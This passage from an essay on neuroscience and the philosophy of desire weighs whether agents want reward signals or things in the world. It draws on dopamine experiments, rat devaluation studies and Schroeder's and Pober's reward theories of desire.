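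A month later, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reported that the amount mice learn from each reward increases in proportion to the time between rewards. By this rule, a mouse would learn as much in an hour from six rewards as from sixty. The paper presents this result as a refutation of the assumption in standard models that more pairings produce more learning. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, had also argued against learning by simple pairing. They found that behaviour depends on how much a cue reduces the animal's uncertainty about when the reward will come, and that dopamine release reflects this too.

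The dispute is still open. If Jeong and colleagues are right, it is less clear that an animal seeking dopamine would seek surprises, since their mice released more dopamine in response to sugar as it became familiar. But dopamine would still help the mice learn what leads to sugar, and that gives no reason to think they want the dopamine rather than the sugar.

Other researchers accept that dopamine signals errors but deny that the errors always concern reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value for the animals. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) reversed the usual order and presented a cue just after the reward. Animals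 normally learn something about such a cue, but they failed to when the researchers silenced dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue. The researchers concluded that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal, not a signal of value.

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) provides the clearest example of a dopamine signal unrelated to value. Mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, and had to go left or right depending on the tones to get a reward. In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved roughly as the standard theory predicts. But in the tail of the striatum, at the back, it rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site and barely responded to rewards.

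The response in the tail became smaller as the mice learned which way to go for each sound. When the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger response again. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore interpret the response as an action prediction error, which is the difference between what the animal does and what it was likely to do in that situation. When they stimulated dopamine release in the tail as a mouse made its choice, the mouse became more likely to make the same choice when it heard that sound again. In their model, the mouse learns from reward errors which action brings a reward, and action errors then make that response more stable. It could not learn to get rewards from action errors alone.

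The dopamine signal makes a mouse repeat what it did, and each repetition makes the signal smaller. A mouse that wanted as much of the signal as possible would instead keep doing new things. This is an unusually clear case of a signal whose effect differs from what an agent would do to get it.

### Whether the brain has a single scale of value

The triggering argument does not depend on dopamine. Its defender could say that dopamine only drives learning, and that the brain compares values when it chooses. That is the usual picture in neuroeconomics, the field that studies how brains make choices. *Neuroeconomics* (Rangel, Camerer and Montague, 2008) breaks a choice into five stages. The brain represents the situation and the available actions, gives each action a value, compares the values, measures how good the outcome is, and learns from it.

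Neuroeconomists call the common scale behind step 1 a common currency. Recordings from single neurons also support it. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, reports that dopamine neurons respond more strongly to a cue when it predicts more juice or a better chance of it. They respond equally to cues that predict the same average amount, so a 50% chance of two drops should produce the same response as one certain drop. Schultz describes other neurons whose firing reflects the value of an object, of an action or of the option chosen. He grants that value is a theoretical construct that doesn't exist in the outside world, but he thinks these signals give it a physical basis in the brain.

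Rangel and colleagues support this picture, but they distinguish three valuation systems, which often conflict. One assigns value to a few innate responses, such as approaching food, another to habits, and the third to actions according to their expected outcomes. Only the third can change the value of an action as soon as the animal's needs change. Step 1 assumes that the brain has to value the options before it selects one, but Rangel and colleagues said it was not known whether this is so.

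*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) defines value as a single number for how much an item is worth, on a scale that covers all goods and does not depend on what else is on offer. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can work out such numbers when it needs to, but doubt that it normally does.

They first argue that choices alone can't show that a brain computes value. As the economist Milton Friedman observed, a good billiards player makes shots as if she had calculated the angles, but nobody thinks she has. Someone looking for a flat might compare the rent first, then the area, and stop as soon as one flat was clearly better, without giving any flat an overall score. People who choose by rules like this can consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of values can produce.

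Their second point concerns the recordings. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That looks more like the result of a comparison than a value used to make one. Other studies found more stable responses, and a neuron with a limited firing range might have to adjust its scale to the rewards available. But most neurons in the area show no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises. With only three or four options in an experiment, neurons that represented only the identity of each option could easily produce this mixture by chance.

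Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether neurons encode value. If they do, two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one picture that promises 0.2 ml. The animal should not have seen the combination before, because it could then simply have learned to recognise it. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test. It is a good test, and it is fair to criticise the field for not running it after two decades of talking about a common currency.

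They also explain how an agent could learn to choose well without values for its options. In an actor-critic design, one part of the agent, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from a situation and calculates prediction errors. The other, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to positive errors and less likely to repeat those that led to negative ones. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always choosing the third, so that its tendencies to choose the four actions have strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This gets the most juice available, but the strengths don't show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

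An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people learn partly in this way. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win them something, and which of two others was less likely to lose them something. They later chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to choose the losing one, although it could only make them lose, apparently because they had learned to pick it over its old alternative. This is hard to explain if they had stored each option's value on a fixed scale. It is easier to explain if the brain rescales values to suit the context, an explanation that Hayden and Niv acknowledge for some similar effects.

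Given this dispute, step 1 may well be true of some choices, such as close ones between similar goods, and false of many others. A defender can still claim that reward signals shaped all the tendencies by which people choose. That seems right, but if the actor selects by the strength of its tendencies, step 2 implies that the agent wants strong tendencies, which nobody does.

Even if neuroscientists found a firing rate that always went up with preference, that wouldn't by itself show that utility is what everyone is after. *The Futile Search for True Utility* (Fumagalli, 2013) gives reasons to doubt that economists should base their theory of decisions on any such measure. In traditional decision theory, utility is a mathematical way of representing preferences, which economists infer from choices. If you pick tea over coffee and coffee over water, an economist can give the drinks the numbers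 3, 2 and 1, and for many purposes 30, 20 and 10 would do as well.

In that sense, anyone with consistent preferences maximises utility, including a person who cares only about her friends. It doesn't follow that she wants utility, because the numbers just represent how she ranks things. If utility is instead a firing rate, we need evidence to show that she maximises it, and a further argument to show that she wants it.

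## Rats that seek a salty taste they had always avoided

If an agent stored only how good or bad things had turned out after a cue, it would never approach a cue that had always come before something disgusting. Rats sometimes do. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, made rats avoid a lever and then, with an injection and no further training, made them seek it out. (This Robinson is Mike, who ran the amygdala experiments, not Terry.)

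The researchers put a tube into the mouth of each of twelve rats, so they could deliver a solution whether or not the rat would have drunk it. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of salt solution (9 per cent sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater). Another lever, on the opposite wall and with its own sound, was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. Pressing the levers did not change what the rat received.

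The rats gaped with disgust at the salt. They learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall, but they approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

After at least fifty pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs, furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, which mimic the brain signals of a sodium shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this condition. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again without delivering any solution.

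The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. One rat went to the spot before the lever came out. They had not yet tasted the salt in their new condition, so they could not have learned that it was now pleasant. Their interest in the sugar lever stayed the same, and they kept ignoring the third lever.

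Over 80 per cent of the rats also responded to the salt lever with the facial movements they make to a pleasant taste. Later that day the researchers gave them the strong solution again, and these movements were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day. That night the rats drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 ml normally. Some days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever.

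Twelve rats is a small sample, but the effect was large and appeared in essentially all of them. Robinson and Berridge admit that learning to like the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to become attracted to another lever, but that would not explain why they stayed uninterested in the third.

### Why a stored value would have stayed negative

Dayan and Berridge (2014) use this experiment in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* to distinguish two ways of predicting value. A model-free learner, like the rat that turned left out of habit, has only stored values, while a model-based learner, like the rat that planned a route to the cheese, uses a world model.

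Suppose each squirt of salt counts as a reward of −1. Over the fifty pairings, prediction errors move the lever's value from 0 towards −1. The injection doesn't change that value, because it changes only when the rat finds out what follows the lever. When the lever first reappears, its value is therefore still close to −1, and a model-free rat should back away.

The drugs can't have worked just by making the rats more excitable in general, because the change had to affect only the salt lever. Multiplying that lever's value of −1 by a larger number would have made it more repulsive, and adding the same bonus to every cue would have made the third lever attractive too. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats must have linked the salt lever with saltiness in particular, not just with something nasty, and that their brains combined this link with the current state of their bodies.

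The rats' return to avoiding the lever is also hard to explain with a stored value. They had liked the strong solution the last time they tasted it, which should have raised the lever's value.

Robinson and Berridge describe the reversal with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving aside later rewards, the cue's current pull is *r* + log κ, where *r* is the learned value and κ represents the state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the pull equals *r*. If *r* is −1 and log κ rises to 2, the pull becomes +1. The formula describes the reversal but assumes that the brain can tell which lever goes with salt, because κ has to rise for that lever and not for the others.

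Theories in which bodily need changes the reward itself also need an extra assumption. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a learner with a drive that tracks how far the body is from its proper balance. This can explain why salt is worth more to an animal that lacks it. To explain why the animal approaches a lever before tasting anything, the theory must also assume that the lever reminds the animal of salt.

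The rats could do this without reasoning. Pavlov thought that a signal for food comes to excite some of the same sensory areas of the brain as the food does. If the lever calls up something like the taste of salt, and a brain short of sodium is built to find that taste attractive, the lever would become attractive too. Dayan and Berridge take this possibility seriously, though they note that animals don't mistake the signal for the food. When a hungry rat learns that another rat's arrival predicts a meal, it greets and grooms the other rat and doesn't try to eat it.

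A defender of the triggering argument could say that the salt lever now set off reward signals, and that the rats were seeking those signals. The first claim is probably true. In other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. When rats short of sodium saw the salt lever, Fos in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons, was over 450 per cent higher than in untreated rats. In part of the nucleus accumbens, it was about 1,700 per cent higher. The shortage alone had much less effect.

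But wanting salt does not seem to depend on dopamine in the accumbens. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons responded differently to salt depending on the animal's sodium balance, yet blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. Dopamine also acts elsewhere in the brain, so this result doesn't rule out a role for it in salt appetite.

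### Working for food that has become disgusting

The rats that nibbled the salt lever were not following a sensible plan, since the metal was not salty and pressing it had never produced salt. Experimenters use a test called outcome devaluation to find out whether a rat does something *in order to* get a particular outcome. They train the animal to work for a food, make the food unappealing to it in a different setting, and see whether it still works for the food.

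Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the aversion came from injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, after they ate the food.

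Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered no food. The rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed it less than the controls did. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

In both groups, pressing had only ever produced food that the rat liked at the time, so a stored value for pressing should have been the same. The rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting. Psychologists call behaviour that passes this test goal-directed.

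However, not all the rats stopped pressing. Dickinson recalled in 2016, in a passage quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, that some of the pressing seemed unaffected by the food's loss of value, and that he and his colleagues had suspected it was habitual. So a single rat may press a lever partly for the food and partly from habit.

### Turning an action into a habit

After enough training, rats can come to press a lever out of habit. They may keep pressing for a food that now disgusts them, at least until it arrives.

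Brain damage can have a similar effect. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) found that rats with damage to the prelimbic area, in the prefrontal cortex, could still press the lever, but even after limited training their pressing did not depend on whether they wanted the food.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when the animal stops experiencing any connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, so repetition itself may not create the habit. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate and rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press. Dickinson pointed out that even brief training favours habit if pressing more brings hardly any more food. Long training does not always produce habits (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985, *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*).

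An animal that fails the test may still have an outcome in mind. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training might make the rat's representation of the outcome less specific, so that it expects something like "tasty food" rather than this particular pellet. If the experimenters then spoil the pellet, the rat may keep working because tasty food in general still appeals to it. This idea is speculative, but if it is right, some apparent habits could be actions with a vague goal.

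### Failed attempts to create habits in people

In a 2009 experiment on habit by Tricomi and colleagues, 31 volunteers pressed keys for two snacks, with a different abstract pattern on the screen for each. They then ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Those who had trained for one day cut back on pressing for that snack, while those who had trained for three days cut back less.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to repeat this in New York and again in Amsterdam. In New York, 64 people worked for M&Ms and Fritos. The one-day group made about 1,900 presses on average and the three-day group about 8,600, but both groups cut back on the unwanted snack about equally. The data gave moderate support to the view that extra training made no difference to this. The Amsterdam replication, with 51 people, failed as well.

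The same researchers made three other attempts using different tasks. In one, people pressed a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one side and counted how often people still pressed the pedal for that wrist. Extra training did not make these presses more common.

Researchers have also tried making the key press prevent the reward, which should stop a goal-directed person but not a habitual one. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, did not detect habits that way either. Tests can also make people look habitual when they are not. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the experimenters don't spoil the outcome enough, people may keep working for it because they still want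 it.

People do have habits, and three days of key presses is little practice compared with twenty years of driving the same way to work. Still, these failures count against the view that stored reward accounts for most of what people do. When a snack was no longer wanted or a precaution no longer needed, people generally noticed and stopped.

### When an animal has to taste the food first

Actions like pressing a lever for food often do not change as soon as the body's needs do, although the salt experiment suggests they would. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reviews experiments in which rats learned to press a lever while hungry and then ate as much as they wanted. They pressed less only after they had eaten the food from the lever while full and found that it was no longer much good. Likewise, rats trained while full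 and tested while hungry pressed more only after they had eaten the food while hungry.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call this incentive learning. They found similar results with illness. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then received lithium chloride, which made them ill. When they next had access to the lever, they pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar solution again in the meantime and found it disgusting.

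Robert Rescorla got a different result. His rats performed the action that had produced the spoiled food less often, even before tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues thought the results might differ because of how close the action was to the reward. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to get sugar solution by pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. Half the rats received lithium chloride right after the sugar, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to link the illness with the sugar.

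The next day, the rats that had been ill straight after the sugar performed the second action, the one just before the reward, less often than the other rats, but performed the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and some of them then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but not the second. The researchers concluded that actions close to the reward depend on the kind of learned attraction seen in the salt experiment, while earlier actions depend on the animal's experience of the outcome.

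That fits the salt experiment fairly well, since the rats approached a cue that came just before the salt. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with reports that rats newly short of sodium failed to perform actions that would have earned them salt. The evidence is mixed, because in some older experiments sodium shortage did make rats press more on a lever they associated with salt.

Incentive learning concerns how an animal finds out what an outcome is worth, which leaves open what the animal wants. A defender of the triggering argument may still see support in it, because if a rat has to taste the food before its behaviour changes, perhaps it cares only about the signal that tasting produces. But a rat that presses a lever for sugar, becomes ill and then tastes the sugar again away from the lever will press less afterwards, even though pressing has never led to anything unpleasant.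 It presses less because it now values the sugar less and knows that the lever delivers sugar.

### How much of the triggering argument survives

The triggering argument fits habits best. When an overtrained rat presses a lever for food that disgusts it, past reward signals determine what it does, and the food has no influence. But the rat presses whether or not anything good will follow, so it is a poor example of a creature seeking reward signals.

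Goal-directed action fits the argument less well. Devaluation experiments answer part of muflax's worry that neurons can only optimise being triggered. Some of the activity in a rat's brain represents a particular food, and the rat works more or less depending on how much it now values that food. A defender of the argument can still insist that the rat uses its idea of the food only to forecast a reward signal, and that it really wants the signal. The experiments don't rule this out, but they give no reason to believe it.

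These results don't show that rats want anything outside their own heads. The researchers squirted the salt into the rats' mouths, and a rat short of sodium would have approached the lever whether it wanted the salt itself or only the taste. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of Kenyan elephants that had chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of smoke back to the mountain. The elephants had to find real rocks to get the taste, even if the taste was all they wanted.

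## Frog legs and the theory that desires are states of the reward system

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder accepts much of the triggering argument's account of the brain but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He holds that a desire is a state of the reward system, the circuits that compare the reward an animal expects with the reward it gets. Yet he thinks people can want things for their own sake, such as their children's welfare or an end to injustice. Reward signals are part of wanting these things, but they aren't what people want. *In Praise of Desire* (2014), by Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder, builds an account of good will and virtue on the same theory.

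### The reward theory of desire

Schroeder's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Desire* (2009), defines the theory as the view that an organism desires a state of affairs, such as a friend having recovered, if it uses representations of that state of affairs to drive reward-based learning.

Suppose Ruth wants a friend to recover from an illness. When she hears that his tests are clear, her brain represents him as healthy, which adds to the reward her reward system registers. If the news is better than the system predicted, it produces a positive prediction error, a learning signal that makes Ruth slightly more likely to repeat whatever led up to the news, such as ringing the hospital. According to Schroeder, her desire is the standing arrangement in her brain that makes representing her friend as healthy contribute to that signal.

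So the desire is the lasting arrangement, not the brief burst of dopamine. Ruth wants her friend to recover even while Ruth is asleep, because the arrangement is still there. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, compares a desire of this kind to a light bulb wired to a switch. The bulb lights up when a representation flips the switch, and it is still there when it is off.

The theory covers only intrinsic desires. Arpaly and Schroeder describe Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he in some sense wanted her to smile. But he probably wanted the smile only because it meant she approved, and he wants her approval for its own sake.

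### Radioman and the rival theories

According to the most widely held theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Warren Quinn objected in 1993 with the example of a man, whom philosophers now call Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. This theory implies that he wants the radios on, but Quinn thought it obvious that he doesn't. The reward theory supports Quinn's view, because a disposition to turn on radios need not involve any learning signal.

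Philosophers disagree about what Radioman lacks. In *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, eds., 2017), Graham Oddie and Daniel Friedrich argue that he sees nothing good in what he does. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply that he would be just as puzzling if he thought turning on radios was good. They suggest that he lacks something wider, such as a tendency to make long-term plans about radios.

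Pober mentions a harder case for the reward theory, a Radioman whose reward system does produce the right signal when he turns on a radio but who is otherwise unchanged. The theory implies that he wants the radios on. That may be acceptable, since he would learn to take the street with the radio shop in it, which looks more like wanting than a tic does. But anyone who thought the original Radioman lacked a desire because he saw no point in turning on radios will think the same of this one.

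Another problem for the action theory is that people seem to want things that none of their actions could bring about. For example, someone may want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. An action theorist can consistently call this a wish instead of a desire, but that looks rather like a way of saving the theory.

A theory that defines desire by pleasure implies that she wants the committee to choose her, because she would be delighted if it did. Galen Strawson supported this kind of theory by imagining creatures called the Weather Watchers. They cannot act and have no disposition to, but they seem to want sunshine, because they are happy when the sun shines and sad when it rains.

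Schroeder rejects the pleasure theory because he thinks pleasure is one of the effects of desire. He points to rats that still enjoyed sweet tastes after losing their dopamine, and to drugs that cause pleasure without acting through the reward system. He also thinks mild depression dulls people's pleasure more than their desires. Leonard Katz, who reviewed Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in 2005, found this part less persuasive. According to Katz, the better pleasure theorists explain an action by the pleasure someone takes *now* in the prospect of it, rather than by a pursuit of later pleasure, so their theory need not make her selfish.

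Schroeder's positive argument is that the reward system is the common cause of the effects people associate with desire, including action, pleasure and some aspects of attention. If one thing produces all of these effects, it is a better candidate for desire than any one of them. The argument depends on a claim about the brain, that these effects do have a single common cause.

### Identifying a kind of mental state with a kind of brain state

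People could pick out water by its look and taste long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O. Schroeder approaches the mind in a similar way, which he calls natural kindism. You start with the familiar role of a mental state, such as getting people to act, and look for what plays that role in the brain. If it turns out to be a single natural kind, roughly a kind that scientists find useful for explanation and prediction, you conclude that the mental state is that kind.

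The search can fail. Paul Griffiths used this method on the emotions in 1997 and concluded that basic emotions such as anger share a single kind of mechanism, but that other emotions depend on quite different ones. He compared "emotion" to "jade", which turned out to name two minerals, and argued that scientists should stop using "emotion" as the name of one thing. Schroeder thinks that desire does depend on a single system, which he identifies in mammals with a circuit linking midbrain dopamine cells and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

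Katz argues that part of Schroeder's case depends on using "reward" in two senses. In a psychology laboratory, a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour, whether or not the animal notices, while in ordinary speech it is something given for merit or for working towards a goal. Schroeder reasons that the theory of reinforcement shows what reward is, and that to be rewarded is to get something you desire, so the theory also shows what desire is. If "reward" changes meaning between these steps, the conclusion doesn't follow. This criticism seems fair, but the argument from a common cause doesn't depend on that step.

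The theory defines the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and how it gets from one to the other. Dopamine cells happen to perform this function in mammals, but a creature with no dopamine and an entirely different chemistry would still have desires if it represented things and learned from them in the right way.

On this theory, a creature with the right kind of reward system would have desires even if it could never move or feel anything. It could want sunny days without being at all pleased by the sun. Schroeder admits in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this is hard to accept, and that his theory of desire is the least plausible one if judged by armchair reflection alone. Michael Bratman and other early critics said much the same. Schroeder can reply that science often shows that what seemed essential to a familiar thing is not. But if sunshine neither moves a creature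 to act nor pleases it, one might reasonably ask in what sense the creature wants sunshine.

A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different doubt, citing rats engineered to have no working dopamine system, which starve unless researchers feed them or stimulate them with caffeine. The reviewer takes this to show that desires may need the dopamine system to produce action, which doesn't mean that all desires are located there. The reviewer suggests that some may come instead from people's judgements about what would be best.

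### How the theory blocks the third step

The reward theory blocks the third step of the triggering argument, that an agent wants things in the world only as a means to reward signals, by separating what makes a state a desire from what the desire is for. Ruth's state is a desire because it is connected to the learning signal, and it is a desire for her friend's recovery because that is what she represents. Schroeder holds that beliefs and desires get their content from the same capacities for representation, so whatever a person can believe to be true, she can also want to be true. If Ruth can believe that her friend is well, there is no further puzzle about how her neurons could be concerned with him. This still leaves open what makes a representation stand for him.

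Suppose the hospital confuses two files and gives Ruth the good news by mistake. Her reward system responds just as it would have if the news were true. But her friend is still ill, so she hasn't got what she wanted, even though she thinks she has.

The theory allows that some people want reward signals. A neuroscientist might become fascinated by the firing of her own dopamine cells, and the thought that they were firing might come to drive her learning. She would then want them to fire, in addition to the other things she wants. According to the triggering argument, everyone intrinsically desires reward signals and nothing else. But most animals presumably can't represent their dopamine cells, and most people never think about them.

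The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* objects that Arpaly and Schroeder are proposing "a kind of psychological egoism", since on their theory reward for the agent drives every action. This would be a serious problem if "reward" meant a benefit to the agent. But in their technical sense, Ruth's reward is her friend's recovery, because representing it drives her learning. Wanting a reward in that sense is no more selfish than wanting anything else. The reviewer is more convincing in saying that the theory gives judgements about what is best no influence of their own, because such judgements can move someone only if they engage the reward system.

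Schroeder's account of hunger is more problematic. He thinks intrinsic desires are stable, but how much you want food depends on how recently you ate. He concludes that you want food only as a means to something else. On his view, you unconsciously want your blood sugar, salt and so on to stay near certain levels, and you want this for its own sake. Katz objects that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely doesn't want it only as a means to maintaining those levels.

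Katz seems right, and the example shows that, on the theory, the object of a desire can be very different from what the agent would take it to be. A rat short of sodium would want a certain level of sodium in its body for its own sake, but not the salt or its taste. That level is outside the rat's head and isn't a reward signal, but wanting it is not much like caring about the outside world.

### A reward signal with nothing represented

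An electrode in the reward system can produce a learning signal without any representation causing it. By Schroeder's definition, the stimulation then fulfils no desire, because the brain doesn't represent anything as being the case. That would defeat the fourth step of the triggering argument, which is that direct stimulation would serve the agent just as well.

The pulse could still create a desire. A rat that got current after pressing a lever might come to want to press it. According to Katz, though, Schroeder counts a representation as an intrinsic desire only if it can keep producing reward signals without its old association with something else. Olds's first lever-pressing rat soon gave up once he turned off the current, so it hardly wanted the lever for its own sake.

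If it wanted a sensation the current produced, it did represent something, and the theory can treat that sensation like any other object of desire.

The result depends on a detail of how desire is defined. *On The Nature and Rationality of Desire* (Mtshali, 2018) defends a similar theory but defines desire as whatever activates the reward system and leads to repeated action. An electric current does both, so by this definition an animal wants current in its brain just as it wants food. That would give a defender of wireheading most of their argument. Schroeder avoids this because he requires a representation to do the activating. Even without the electrode case, he needs this requirement to explain what a desire is for.

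As Pober explains the original theory, the system's measure of reward can't be inaccurate, because how much reward an animal gets just is how much the system registers. If the current acts on that measure, the rat really receives a great deal of reward, though nothing rewarding has happened and none of its desires has come true. This is consistent, but still odd for a theory on which to desire something is to treat it as a reward.

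### Marge and Homer

Jeremy Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system, but he thinks they chose the wrong states. He asks us to imagine Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting. At a dinner party she tries some to avoid upsetting her host. She loves them and from then on orders them whenever she can.

Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it. When he bites into it, it is far too sweet.

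Suppose Marge's reward system predicts 0 from the frog legs and she receives 1, while Homer's predicts 1 from the Milky Way and he receives 0. Her prediction error is +1 and his is −1. The original theory connects desire with the reward received, so it implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer did not want the Milky Way he was eagerly unwrapping. Pober thinks this gets both cases backwards.

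He admits that the original theory has an answer. Perhaps Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Perhaps Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed a Milky Way would provide it. People often don't know exactly what they want, and Schroeder is happy to accept that we have desires nobody had suspected. But it is more natural to say that Marge came to want frog legs after trying them, and that Homer wanted the Milky Way and was disappointed.

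Pober therefore proposes that to desire P is for one's reward system to predict that P will be rewarding. He identifies the desire with a lasting disposition to respond to signs of P. On his view, a trained monkey wants juice because its reward system responds to the light that predicts juice. In the equation, desire then corresponds to *V*, the reward predicted, rather than *r*, the reward received.

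The reward system's forecast is separate from a person's beliefs. Marge dreaded frog legs because of what she believed about them, while Homer's watering mouth was a sign of his reward system's forecast. A smoker may be quite sure that the next cigarette will taste foul, but if her reward system forecasts otherwise, then on Pober's theory she wants it.

This version gets some support from the rats that kept pressing a lever for food when they were full, until they had tasted the food while full. If desire depends on the reward received, the rats had already stopped wanting the food and were working for it by mistake. If desire depends on the reward expected, they kept wanting the food until they learned that it was less rewarding when they were full. The second description is simpler, although Schroeder could again say that the rats had wanted something else and were wrong about how to get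 it.

The revision also matters for the triggering argument. Suppose that brain stimulation gives a rat a sensation it would find very rewarding. The original theory seems to imply that the rat wanted this sensation before anyone implanted an electrode, just as Marge had wanted frog legs. Pober's theory implies that it did not, because its reward system learned to expect such a sensation only from the first few pulses.

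### Whether the desire comes before the reward

Pober's main argument is that desires have to make people act before they get what they want, but the reward system can't register the reward from a Milky Way until Homer has it. Before then, only the forecast can change, so the active desire that makes him unwrap the bar must be activity in the forecast. Pober adds that a standing desire is the arrangement that becomes active in this way, so it must belong to the forecast too.

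It is hard to deny that the forecast is the immediate cause of the action. The inference from this to a conclusion about standing desires is weaker, because a state can help cause an action without being the last one to become active before it. A monkey forecasts reward when the light comes on because juice has rewarded it in the past. Schroeder could therefore say that the monkey's desire is its readiness to be rewarded by juice, and that the monkey learned to make the forecast because of this desire. Arpaly and Schroeder say that desires commonly cause impulses to act but don't have to. Pober objects that this puts desire one step away from what moves us, which is a drawback of the original theory but doesn't refute it.

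Arpaly and Schroeder considered and rejected the idea that desires are predictions, because predictions can be true or false, unlike desires. If you want a sunny day and it rains, you are unlucky, but your desire wasn't mistaken.

This objection relies on the common idea that a belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire is for the world to change to fit it. In reply, Pober borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bence Nanay between what a state represents and what we do with it. Suppose you believe it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, and you also want it to be. Sunny weather would make the belief true and satisfy the desire, so the two states represent the same thing. But you should do different things with them. If you wake up to a grey sky, you should give up the belief. If you had a machine that controlled the weather, the desire would be a reason to use it. A desire can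 therefore have the content of a prediction, as long as we don't treat it the way we treat a belief.

One difficulty with this reply is that the reward system does revise its forecasts as if they were beliefs. When the Milky Way disappoints Homer, the prediction error lowers the forecast to fit what happened. Still, this may be how desires ought to behave, since people tend to stop wanting things that disappoint them. And if the shop has no Milky Ways, Homer's forecast of how good one would be needn't change, so he can try another shop, as people do when they want something.

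If a desire is a prediction of how much reward is coming, someone could also revive the triggering argument by concluding that the agent wants the reward, or even the signal that registers it. Pober avoids this by treating the desire as a desire for whatever the system expects to be rewarding. Homer expects a Milky Way to be rewarding, so he wants a Milky Way. This choice is sensible, but the neuroscience doesn't require it. A defender of the triggering argument would need a reason to choose otherwise.

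### Whether addicts are less to blame

Arpaly and Schroeder think how much praise or blame people deserve depends on the intrinsic desires they act on. They compare someone who leaves their infant children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with someone who does it to watch a football match. Both have behaved terribly, but most of us probably think a little less badly of the cocaine user if addiction is the cause.

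The reward theory seems at first to make the addict a worse person, because the addict apparently wants the drug more than almost anything. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that addiction mainly distorts the brain's predictions of reward. Drugs flood the brain with dopamine, so the reward system keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Suppose a dose brings 2 units of reward but the system predicts 10. On the original theory, the addict's desire has a strength of about 2, and the rest of the motivation to take the drug comes from a faulty prediction, for which the addict isn't to blame.

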